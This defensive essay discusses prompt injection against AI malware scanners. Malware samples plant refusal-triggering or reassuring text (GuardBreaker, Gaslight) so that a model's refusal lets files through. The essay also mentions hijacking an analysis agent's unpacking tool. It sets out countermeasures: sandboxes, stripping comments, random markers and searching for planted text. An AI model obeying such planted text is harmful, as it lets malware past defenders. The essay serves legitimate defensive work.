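If a pipeline blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious", a refusal has the same effect as a benign verdict. An attacker can then get malware through by making the model refuse, even if they can't make it label the file harmless. GuardBreaker and Gaslight could succeed only against a pipeline that lets files through when the model gives no verdict, or against an analyst who stopped investigating when the tool failed.

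According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese news report, ESET advises companies to know what their tool inspects and what happens when it refuses or can't finish, never to let one language model alone decide whether code is safe, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks.

The next check should work without reading the same text. A sandbox is a good choice because it runs the program, and a comment about weapons does not affect how the program runs. A second language model is less reliable because the same text may well make it refuse too. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* quotes Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for AI, who argues that some of the other security layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells such layers, but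 his argument is sound for this attack.

Escalation adds work even when nobody is attacking. In the invented test, the model refused or failed to finish on 2% of runs with the original files. If ordinary files had the same rate, a service that receives 50,000 of them would escalate 1,000. At the eight seconds per file that OBELISK's emulator needed, one machine could run those 1,000 in a little over two hours. Analysts could not read that many, so they should see only the files that are still undecided after the sandbox run. An attacker might also submit thousands of files with planted text to overload the later checks. Grouping near-copies first would limit the extra work.

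### Keeping the text away from the model

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model sees a script, and replacing variable names with neutral ones so that a reassuring name can't influence the verdict. Removing comments should work well against the notices in its experiment, but the models still missed about a third of the original scripts, on average, when no notices had been added.

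It would not have removed the text in Gaslight or Check Point's prototype, because both are compiled programs and the text is part of their data. An analyst often needs that data, since it can include the addresses a program contacts. A pipeline could give the model only addresses, file names and function calls, and leave out whole sentences. The model would then lose some evidence, so the tester should measure ordinary detection again.

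SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile input and to be prepared to keep it out of the model. If the model needs the text, developers can surround each file with new random markers. A malware author who doesn't know the markers can't imitate them, as Gaslight's author tried to do, but the model may still obey an instruction between them.

For long files, Cloudflare suggests prioritizing code that does something and separating known library code from the customer's own. The pipeline could also split a file into parts and have the model read each one, but this takes more calls and may miss malicious behaviour that is clear only when several parts are read together. In either case, the software should record which parts the model received.

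A model that can call other programs needs tighter limits. ESET has warned, according to ITmedia, that attackers could hijack an agent's call to an unpacking tool to run or spread malware. The agent should therefore work on an isolated machine that the defender can erase afterwards, and it should not be able to release a file.

### Planted text as a warning sign

Planted text has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it. Ordinary programs have little reason to tell an AI scanner that they are harmless, so text that does this is another reason to suspect a file. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's analysis system flagged the prototype as malicious and added that the file attempted a prompt injection.

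Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes how Talos searches for such text with CAIRN, a tool that uses only information about files and doesn't need to download or run them. CAIRN's first level of evidence requires only the presence of AI-related text. The second requires a combination of signs that the malware uses AI, and the third is for confirmed malware families.

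The search has to happen before the pipeline removes comments, or the warning will be lost with them. Fetterman's argument that planted text must always be plain text, and is therefore always detectable, seems a little too strong. A search for known sentences will miss new wording or another language. An agent that decodes hidden data during its analysis could also encounter text that no search of the original file would have found, so the pipeline should search the decoded material as well.

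Legitimate files can also contain instructions for language models. Developers of AI applications store prompts in their code, and security researchers publish examples of injections. Since harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones, even a small share with such text could cause many false alarms. Finding such text is a good reason to run the file in a sandbox, but it shouldn't decide the verdict alone. Otherwise an attacker could plant a sentence in copies of a harmless program and have them labelled as malware, much as Lan and colleagues did with a small file that antivirus engines recognised.
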